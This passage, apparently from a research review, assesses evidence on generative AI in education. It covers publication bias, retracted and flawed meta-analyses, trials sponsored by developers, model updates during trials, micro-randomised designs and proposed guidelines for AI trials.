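| Strohmaier and colleagues, November 2026 | 37 | 0.52 |

These averages are around ten times the 0.06 SD that large commissioned trials of school programmes typically find. Either ChatGPT works far better than those programmes or something is wrong with the studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, finds a much smaller average effect on learning, which stays between 0.06 and 0.21 SD whichever single study is left out.

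Critics soon found serious errors in Wang and Fan's paper, but its journal took almost a year to act. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* lists data extraction errors and inconsistent reporting, and its authors asked for editorial action after two weeks of fruitless correspondence with Wang and Fan. The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". By then, other researchers had cited it hundreds of times, according to Ben Williamson in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

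Some of the problems were visible in the list of studies. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) examined the 20 articles that Wang and Fan used and Deng and colleagues did not. One was a duplicate, one had itself been retracted, one did not compare an AI group with a control group, and one was another meta-analysis. Wang and Fan's other 31 articles also appear in Deng's review, so the two papers were never independent confirmations of each other. Lawson and colleagues' paper, accepted in June 2026, mentions no retraction of Deng's review.

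Other syntheses have similar faults. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that a 2026 meta-analysis of maths studies by Liu (not the Liu at Maryland) counted 22 studies as eligible, including some without control groups, which its own rules excluded. They also cite Patrick O'Neill's audit of 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education, which found serious problems in every one.

### The studies nobody published

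Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study because of its result. Suppose the true effect of a chatbot is 0.20 SD and many teams test it, each with 60 students. Every team that finds a statistically significant benefit publishes, and one in ten of the others does. The average published effect will then be about 0.42 SD. A meta-analysis of 50 such papers would leave out about 190 unpublished studies. Its margin of error would be about ±0.08, so its confidence interval would lie well above the true effect.

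Meta-analysts have several ways of looking for this:

- *Egger's test* checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones.
- *Trim-and-fill* adds imaginary studies until small studies are spread evenly around the average.
- *Fail-safe N* is the number of unpublished null results it would take to make the average non-significant.
- *Selection models* estimate how much likelier significant results are to appear in print, then give the published non-significant ones extra weight. In the example, each of those would count ten times.

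Methods for detecting publication bias often disagree. In *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), Egger's test found clear asymmetry for academic outcomes (p < 0.001), while trim-and-fill added no studies. The paper treats its core conclusions as safe, partly because the fail-safe N was 4,583. A high fail-safe N is weak reassurance, because a literature that selects significant results will contain many of them. The 50 papers in the example would have a fail-safe N of about 2,400 even though their average is twice the true effect.

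Six days after Wang and Fan's paper came out, František Bartoš and colleagues posted a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. When they corrected for publication bias, the estimated effects shrank greatly and the evidence for any benefit disappeared. The corrected data were too weak to show whether ChatGPT has an effect.

Bartoš and colleagues then did the same on a much larger scale in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which pools 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. The corrected average is 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected one, with a 95% credible interval from 0.000 to 0.323. The prediction interval runs from −1.5 to +1.9. If true effects are normally distributed, that range implies that the true effect would be harmful in roughly two in five new studies. None of the subgroups they examined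 showed a consistent benefit, and studies published after 2023 had results much like those of earlier ones.

I trust the direction of that correction more than the exact value of 0.196. O'Neill's complaint about meta-analyses that treat "AI" as one intervention also applies to a pool of 67 meta-analyses. The asymmetry that Egger's test detects can also arise without publication bias, since a teacher with 30 students may run a more intensive programme than a district with 3,000.

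Strohmaier and colleagues used the same family of bias-correction models on their maths studies and found no evidence of publication bias. Their average effect was 0.52 SD (credible interval 0.32 to 0.72). The two most careful syntheses therefore have conflicting results, but they cover different studies, and with only 37 papers a moderate bias could easily go undetected.

Even without publication bias, there are reasons to doubt the 0.52. Seventeen of the 37 studies used no random assignment, and only three tested students after a delay. The 12 studies that randomised individual students average 0.35 SD, although the evidence that study design affects the results is inconclusive. The analysis also estimates an effect of 0.39 SD for one hour of use, plus 0.14 for each doubling of hours. Extending this trend to the 10.8 hours that students practised in the second year of the Khanmigo trial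 gives almost 0.9 SD, but the trial found 0.084.

The more useful part of *LLAMA LIMA* may be its comparison of the roles AI played. Effects averaged 0.68 SD where AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 SD where it replaced one, though only four studies tested replacement. Heterogeneity between studies is still 0.42 SD. By a rough calculation, the average true effect in a new study could lie between −0.3 and +1.4 SD, so a school can't predict its own likely result from the pooled figure.

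### An effect in search of a cause

Correcting for missing studies assumes that the published ones measure what they claim to. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these studies don't, using Deng's meta-analysis as an example. They set three conditions for interpreting an effect, and Lawson and colleagues later checked all 63 comparisons Deng had pooled against related conditions.

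The first condition is a precise description of the treatment. One student may use ChatGPT to fix grammar and another may use it as a tutor, and we wouldn't expect those uses to teach the same amount. Lawson and colleagues found that only half of the comparisons described the ChatGPT condition completely enough to repeat it. An average over many uses still shows whether ChatGPT tends to help if the uses in the studies resemble those in ordinary schools, but that is hard to check when the studies don't describe them.

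Weidlich and colleagues also require a clear account of what the control group did. They draw on a dispute dating from 1983, when Richard Clark argued that teaching methods, not media, affect learning. If only the students with ChatGPT get feedback on their essays, the gain may come from the feedback, which a teacher could also give. Lawson and colleagues judged that teaching methods matched in 11 comparisons and differed in 19, of which 18 favoured the ChatGPT group. The other 33 papers did not give enough information to tell.

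Robert Kozma replied to Clark in 1991 that a medium's particular capabilities can make a method work. For example, no teacher can comment on 30 drafts in the same minute. If ChatGPT provides feedback that students otherwise wouldn't get, a school deciding whether to adopt it should count that feedback as part of the benefit. I find this convincing for purchasing decisions, and Lawson and colleagues accept it as long as researchers credit the whole "instructional package". But the argument does not support the claim that ChatGPT itself was the cause.

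The third condition is an outcome that measures learning. Fourteen of the 63 comparisons had no direct test of learning, only measures such as motivation or self-reported progress. In seven more, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. Deng and colleagues labelled their main outcome "academic performance", which arguably includes assisted work, but their paper's title is a question about learning.

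Weidlich and colleagues audited a subset of the studies and found that only a small minority met all three conditions. Lawson and colleagues could confirm that the groups had matching methods, practice and study time in only 6 of 63 comparisons. The number rises to 43 if missing information is counted in a study's favour. Most studies in this literature therefore report too little to show whether their comparisons were fair, which does not mean that their findings are wrong.

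Only one of the 27 comparisons where ChatGPT users did better on a direct test of learning had clearly comparable groups, and none of the nine ties did. The audit therefore can't show that confounding distinguishes the positive results from the others. Weidlich and colleagues conclude that the pooled effects may overstate or understate the benefit.

### Stanford's stricter filter

Another approach is to throw out the weak studies first. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) used What Works Clearinghouse standards to screen studies of tutoring software in American schools, and kept 18 of 2,218. Stanford's AI Hub for Education reviews the evidence on generative AI without pooling it. Its March 2026 review, by Fesler and colleagues, found 20 papers with strong causal evidence, none of them about students in American schools.

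The November update, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, adds 32 papers, for a total of 52. It covers papers released between October 2025 and June 2026, so it leaves out the Maryland and 19-university trials. Of 868 new papers in Stanford's collection, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 185 of these from 1 to 3 on eight criteria taken from the Clearinghouse's handbook, including confounding, baseline equivalence and whether the test was fair, and rejected any paper that scored a 1 on any criterion. Researchers then read the 81 that passed and 16 that had not been screened. Nobody read the 104 that the model rejected, and the review acknowledges that some good studies may be among them.

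The filter does little to exclude small studies. Three of the new papers had 20, 22 and 24 participants. With 24 people in two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about ±0.8 SD.

Five of the new student studies took place in American schools:

- The NUMI experiment found no overall gain on a delayed test.
- A trial of Google's Learn Your Way, with 58 high-school students recruited through a research agency, found higher scores than with a digital textbook, both immediately and three to seven days later.
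- The ALEKS study found worse supervised results on problems that students could paste into a chatbot.
- Two quasi-experiments with Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool for sixth-graders, found higher state test scores. One of them found no significant difference on a second standardised test.

Only the first is a large randomised trial, and it lasted one class period. The review warns that its findings "should not be treated as broadly generalizable" across American schools. Its central finding is that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. Students often enjoy working with AI even when they learn no more from it. For teachers, the best evidence is that AI helps them give more and better feedback. The review found no evidence on whether learning gains last.

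Walker and colleagues suggest reasons why results conflict, such as whether a tutor eventually reveals the answer. Some of the conflict may also be noise. If every tool had the same true effect of 0.3 SD and each study had 100 students, only about a third of the studies would find a significant benefit, and a reader would call the evidence mixed. If the studies are good enough to pool, a meta-analysis can separate noise from real differences between tools by estimating $\tau$, which sorting studies by significance can't do.

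Reviews and meta-analyses also need comparable outcomes. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* reports that only 12% of the studies it examined used standardised achievement tests, and 10% used real-life outcomes such as course grades.

### Small studies and interested sponsors

Researchers knew long before ChatGPT that a study's methods affect the size of the effect it finds. *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) compared 645 studies of school programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large in small studies as in large ones, in published articles as in unpublished reports, and on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. Quasi-experiments also found larger effects than randomised trials. Each difference remained after Cheung and Slavin controlled for the others, so a small published study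 that uses its experimenters' own test tends to report a larger effect for several separate reasons. Many studies in the ChatGPT meta-analyses fit that description.

In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, Betsy Wolf and colleagues (2020) used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse and found substantially larger effects when a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned the evaluation. They also found evidence that this wasn't simply because developers with better products pay for more trials.

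A developer can make a product look more effective than it is without falsifying anything. It can choose enthusiastic schools, provide more support than a paying customer would get, or favour a test close to what the product teaches. It can also choose which trials to publish. If a company runs ten trials of a useless product, each with 400 students, and releases only the best result, it will on average report a benefit of about 0.15 SD. A reviewer who checks that trial against the Clearinghouse's standards might find nothing wrong with it.

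Developers ran, funded or analysed many of the AI trials, including those of LearnLM, Medly and both Copilot products. Google also co-ran a trial in Sierra Leone in which maths scores rose by 0.26 SD. Developers' involvement doesn't make the results false, but Wolf's finding is a reason to expect somewhat smaller effects when someone else repeats a developer's trial, and to want an independent trial before spending much money.

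Williamson fears that academic research on AI in education has become so unreliable that technology companies will end up as the main trusted source. Google is running school trials, and OpenAI has built its own tools for measuring what students learn with ChatGPT. Companies have the money and usage data to run better trials than most universities can. Readers could trust those trials more if companies registered them in advance, used tests written by others, and gave outside evaluators a contractual right to publish whatever they found. If a company published every trial, as the Education Endowment Foundation does, readers could also see how many had failed.

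## Whether these standards suit AI

Publishing every trial would make company research easier to trust, but some researchers doubt that conventional trials suit AI at all. When the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) began work in 2002, most products schools bought changed little from year to year, whereas a provider can now replace the model inside an AI tutor overnight.

### Models change before a trial ends

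A large trial can take two years to plan, run and publish. If the provider replaces the model in that time, and the effect depends on the model, the published result describes a product that no longer exists. Harrison and colleagues, who ran the GCSE micro-trials, call a product that changes in this way a "moving intervention".

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how access to a language model changes human performance, in fields from education to biosecurity. One interviewee had seen a model start refusing more requests while keeping the same name, and could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues list nine difficulties and class only this kind of unannounced change as specific to language models. The other eight also occur in ordinary trials, but the usual remedies fall short for four of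 them, including contamination of the comparison group and participants' uneven skill with AI. The interviews can't show how often these difficulties distort results, and ten of the 16 people had worked on only one such study.

An update in the middle of a trial doesn't necessarily invalidate the comparison. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.10 SD with the old model and 0.20 SD with the new one, and everyone switches halfway through. The estimated effect will be about 0.15 SD, which is fair for that period but doesn't match the effect of either version.

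Model updates are a bigger problem when participants join at different times. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a trial of chatbots that talked to Reddit users about their toxic comments, dealt with this by running two waves, each with its own control group, and adjusting for the OpenAI model in use. The chatbots made no detectable difference to behaviour. Providers could also guarantee researchers one fixed model version for the length of a trial.

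Harrison and colleagues point out that functions such as feedback and adaptive practice change more slowly than the model behind them, and that teaching aims change more slowly still. The weakest premise is therefore that a new model makes old results worthless. A useful way to check an old finding is to ask whether it would change if the model stopped making mistakes.

Some findings clearly depend on the model tested, such as the size of the practice gain in the Turkish high-school trial, where GPT-4 solved only half of the problems. METR's 19% slowdown and the share of LearnLM's messages that tutors had to edit are also specific to particular models.

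Findings about engagement and help-seeking should last longer. A better model still cannot teach a child who never logs on, and students who can get homework answers from a chatbot have even more reason to ask when the answers are reliable. Findings about dependence are less certain to last. In the British trial that varied a chatbot's warmth, attachment depended on the model's manner, which a company can change in any update, but the result should still apply to later models that are about as warm, however capable they are. Trials that assign a feature, such as warmth or hints, therefore tend to stay relevant longer than trials of a whole product.

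Even these findings can go out of date, because people change too. One of Paskov's interviewees expected a complete novice to gain little from generative AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of practice.

### An average hides who gains and who loses

If the invented school's tutor raises the average score by one point, it may have helped every student by one point, or it may have helped half of them by five points and harmed the other half by three. No trial can directly identify the students who were harmed. In the second case, if the harm was unrelated to ability, the standard deviation of scores would be about 10.8 instead of 10, but 100 students in each group are too few to detect that difference.

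Researchers can compare the effects on groups they defined in advance, such as weak and strong readers, but they need many more students. With $N$ students split evenly between two conditions and two subgroups, the variance of the average effect is $4\sigma^2/N$. Each subgroup's effect rests on half the students, so the variance of the difference between them is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau_1 - \hat\tau_2) = \frac{8\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{N} = \frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

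Estimating the difference in effect between two groups of students as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many students. In the Medly trials, the average effect was 2.56 marks. The estimated gap in effect between disadvantaged students and others was 0.57 marks, with a confidence interval from −2.25 to 3.39, so the true gap could be larger than the average effect.

The objection is a good reason to run bigger trials rather than rely on usage data, which can't separate a tutor's effect on weak readers from the effects of other differences between them and stronger readers.

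### Strict standards reward what is easy to test

The WWC requires reliable outcome measures and, for main findings in reading and maths, independent ones. There are many good maths tests but few good tests of judgement or curiosity. A company that wants a high rating therefore has a reason to build a fractions tutor rather than pursue aims that are harder to measure.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects formal hypothesis testing for studies of this kind. It reports running volunteers through a test protocol and concludes that the goal should be a rich description of how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description can reveal things that no test was designed to find, but a school has to decide whether to buy a product, and it needs to know whether the apparent benefit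 could be due to chance.

Without a standard outcome to measure, researchers often choose something narrower than a maths test. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, note that the choice of outcome often depends on what a digital platform already records. Because health is harder to track, for instance, health projects sometimes measure whether people engage with messages. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to show how such proxies relate to people's welfare, or to collect data on better outcomes.

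Measures of broad outcomes, such as writing or judgement, can meet strict standards. Trained graders can mark essays or medical diagnoses without knowing which students used AI, provided that the graders agree with each other often enough. Such grading costs much more than a multiple-choice test, so funders who care about these outcomes will have to pay for it.

### Withholding a useful tool is unfair

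If the tool works, students in the comparison group miss its benefits during a school year they can't repeat. But the trial is needed because nobody yet knows whether the tool works. It could also do harm, and giving every class the plain GPT-4 chat page would have lowered exam scores at the Turkish school. In most school trials, the comparison students also keep everything they would have had without the trial. When a school can afford only 100 licences, a lottery is at least as fair as giving them to the keenest students.

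Feelings of unfairness can still affect the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that participants who know they are missing out on the AI may stop trying, which makes the AI look better, or may work harder to prove they don't need it, which makes it look worse. The paper recommends offering them the AI after the study, although this ends the comparison.

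The objection to withholding a feature from a control group is much stronger when good evidence already shows that the feature helps. Researchers should not withhold a crisis-line link from suicidal chatbot users, for example, but they can give everyone the link and randomise how the chatbot presents it.

### Faster designs and what they give up

Small classroom trials are one way to keep up with new AI versions. Harrison and colleagues treat the first trial's result as provisional and would test it in later trials, with other students and newer versions, until the results can be combined. A single trial is very imprecise. The 39 Medly trials had about 17 students each at the final test, which gives each trial a margin of error of nearly ±1 SD before any adjustment for the pre-test. Because the trials were run quickly, they also provided little information about what happened in class, with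 teachers returning surveys for only six of the 39.

Staggered rollouts take little extra effort. One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, so they could let researchers compare users who have the product with those still waiting for it, though only until the last group gets it.

Technology companies mostly rely on A/B tests, which randomly show users one of two versions of a product and compare what the software records. A large company can assign a million people in a day and repeat the test for every update. But both groups have the product, so the test can't measure the effect of anything the two versions share. The same limit applied when OpenAI and MIT compared ways of using ChatGPT.

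The recorded outcome may also indicate the opposite of the real effect, as practice scores did in the Turkish trial. Microsoft Design's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* describes a team that redefined success as users completing their task. Repeat queries then fell by nearly a third, which a company that measured engagement by queries would have recorded as a decline. The article also warns that AI companies often use the same behavioural data to evaluate and train a system, so the system can optimise for its own feedback loop.

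### Micro-randomised trials

The GCSE trials assigned each student once, whereas a micro-randomised trial reassigns the same person each time a feature could be used. It can therefore produce useful estimates from a class far too small for an ordinary trial.

Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, used this design with 25 graduate students of psychotherapy over five weeks. Students practised by talking aloud to an AI that played a patient. After each session, the software picked one of four review activities at random, each with a 25% chance:

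- written reflection on the session as a whole, without AI feedback
- written reflection on specific things the student had said, without AI feedback
- reflection on the whole session, with AI feedback
- reflection on specific responses, with AI feedback and a suggested alternative to compare with each

The students completed 171 practice sessions, with a median of seven random assignments per student. Assigning each student only once would have left about six people in each condition.

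For activity $k$ after session $t$, the effect is

$$E\bigl[Y_t(\bar A_{t-1}, k)\bigr] - E\bigl[Y_t(\bar A_{t-1}, 0)\bigr]$$

where $Y_t$ is an outcome measured soon afterwards, 0 is the reference activity (here the first on the list), and $\bar A_{t-1}$ stands for all the activities the student had been assigned before. The formula averages over those histories.

Students rated the last activity 1.29 points higher than the first on a seven-point scale of how much they had learned (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). Ratings of the other two did not differ detectably from the first. In the next session, however, students who had just had the last activity used strong questions less, according to an automatic classifier. Louie and colleagues suggest that these students may have been trying other techniques. Another possibility is that they enjoyed the activity more than they learned from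 it.

Two problems weaken the result. Students gave ratings after only 91 of the 171 sessions, and those who found an activity dull may have been less likely to rate it. A software fault also affected 48% of the occasions when students should have reflected on the whole session, so some students never saw the questions. The main analysis excludes those occasions. Including them, which is closer to an intention-to-treat analysis, lowers the estimate to 1.00.

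The main weakness of a micro-randomised trial is in measuring long-term effects. Suppose hints raise a student's score by 3 marks in the session where they appear but lower it by 1 mark in every later session, because the student has practised less. Earlier hints are equally common before sessions with and without hints, so their effects cancel out and the estimated gain is 3 marks. But in the seventh session, a student who had always received hints would score 3 marks less than one who never had. The design can help to choose between features, but it is poorly suited to measuring how a term of using AI affects someone's skills.

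It doesn't guarantee up-to-date results either. The paper was published in 2026, but its feedback came from a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model.

### Thirty-three guidelines for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper from May 2026, proposes a common standard for AI trials in any field. It has five principles:

- *Construct validity:* the outcome measures the ability in question and not a convenient proxy.
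- *Internal validity:* access to the AI caused the difference.
- *External validity:* the researchers state which people, tasks and AI versions the result applies to.
- *Statistical conclusion validity:* the data are strong enough to support the claim.
- *Transparency, repeatability and verification:* other people can check the work and repeat it.

The 33 guidelines turn these into specific steps. Many agree with the WWC's rules, but the WWC rates finished studies, while the guidelines are also meant to help researchers plan new ones.

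| Issue | WWC research rating | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance | Not part of the rating | p < 0.005 for new causal claims |
| Attrition | Numerical limits | Researchers set thresholds in advance and monitor each group |
| Pre-registration | No effect on the rating | Expected, with every departure reported |
| Model version | No specific rule | Fix the version where possible, and record settings and prompts |
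| Contamination | Not part of the rating | Track AI use in both groups with logs or browser extensions, or block it |
| Skill with AI | No specific rule | Measure it before random assignment and balance the groups on it |

The last three rows are the most useful additions. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about other ways to handle contamination, such as lending participants restricted laptops or offering an "amnesty" in which they can admit to using AI without penalty. Excluding participants who admit to it would undo the random assignment, so researchers should use the admissions only to interpret the main result.

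The significance threshold of 0.005 is more debatable. The argument for it is that early studies set precedents in a new field, so false positives are especially harmful. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. A trial needs about 1.7 times as many people to keep 80% power at 0.005 as at 0.05.

Where a field has no benchmarks, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD. Education has benchmarks, and they are much lower. A trial designed to detect 0.3 SD at the stricter threshold needs about 590 people. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, the average in large commissioned school trials, a trial of that size has about a 2% chance of finding a significant benefit, and any significant estimate of benefit will be at least 0.23 SD. In small trials, a stricter threshold therefore worsens the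 winner's curse, the tendency of significant results to overstate the true effect.

It also protects only against chance. The Medly and Nigerian results pass easily even though those trials lost 31% and 43% of their participants, while the Khanmigo result and METR's slowdown fail despite much less missing data. According to the guidelines, strength on one principle can't make up for weakness on another, which is why they discourage partial adoption. Nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 improves research.

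### Waiting for trials, and the burden of proof

People use AI while researchers are planning trials, so any harm or benefit builds up before anyone measures it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding very strong evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks. They point out that in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay action and protect industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that policymakers should draw on modelling, simulations and historical experience as well as observed harm.

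The psychologist Amy Orben and the researcher Nathan Matias propose a system of "minimum viable evidence". As the University of Cambridge describes it, the system would require less evidence to start testing remedies when a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests. Companies would then gain less from secrecy. The lower standard applies to testing a remedy, which is a much smaller step than banning a product.

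Others worry about acting on weak evidence. The World Happiness Report (2026) warns that policies based on overstated findings can fail or cause harm of their own. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, want researchers to fix the persistent flaws in studies of social media and young people before many similar studies of AI appear.

Researchers also disagree about what the social media evidence shows. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Literature summaries usually favour the trials' findings, a practice Bak-Coleman and colleagues dispute. Trials can miss harm that occurs through other people. If a trial takes chatbots away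 from one student, that student's friends still have theirs and may still be less inclined to talk to the student.

Much of the disagreement goes away if estimating an effect and deciding what to do about it have separate standards. The same rules on attrition and comparison groups should apply whether a study reports harm or benefit, because a biased estimate is equally wrong in both directions. The probability of harm that justifies action can still vary. If $C$ is the cost of acting when the product is harmless and $H$ is the net benefit of acting when it is harmful, acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds

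$$\frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose acting on a suspected danger would bring a net benefit of 19 units if the danger is real. A reminder to take a break, which would cause one unit of annoyance if the danger is not real, is worth adding if the probability of danger is above 5%. Withdrawing a popular AI tutor, which would deprive users of 19 units of benefit if the danger is not real, requires a probability above 50%. Similarly, a school can reasonably try a cheap tool on weaker evidence than it would need for an expensive one that is hard to remove.

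To support a claim that its product is safe, a company also needs a confidence interval that excludes any harm large enough to matter. If a chatbot makes people 0.2 SD lonelier on average, a trial with 50 people in each group has only about a 17% chance of finding a significant effect, and less than 4% at the 0.005 threshold. The company could truthfully report "no significant harm" while having learned almost nothing about whether the chatbot is safe. The British trial of chatbot warmth met this standard for average emotional health, though an average can't rule out rare crises.
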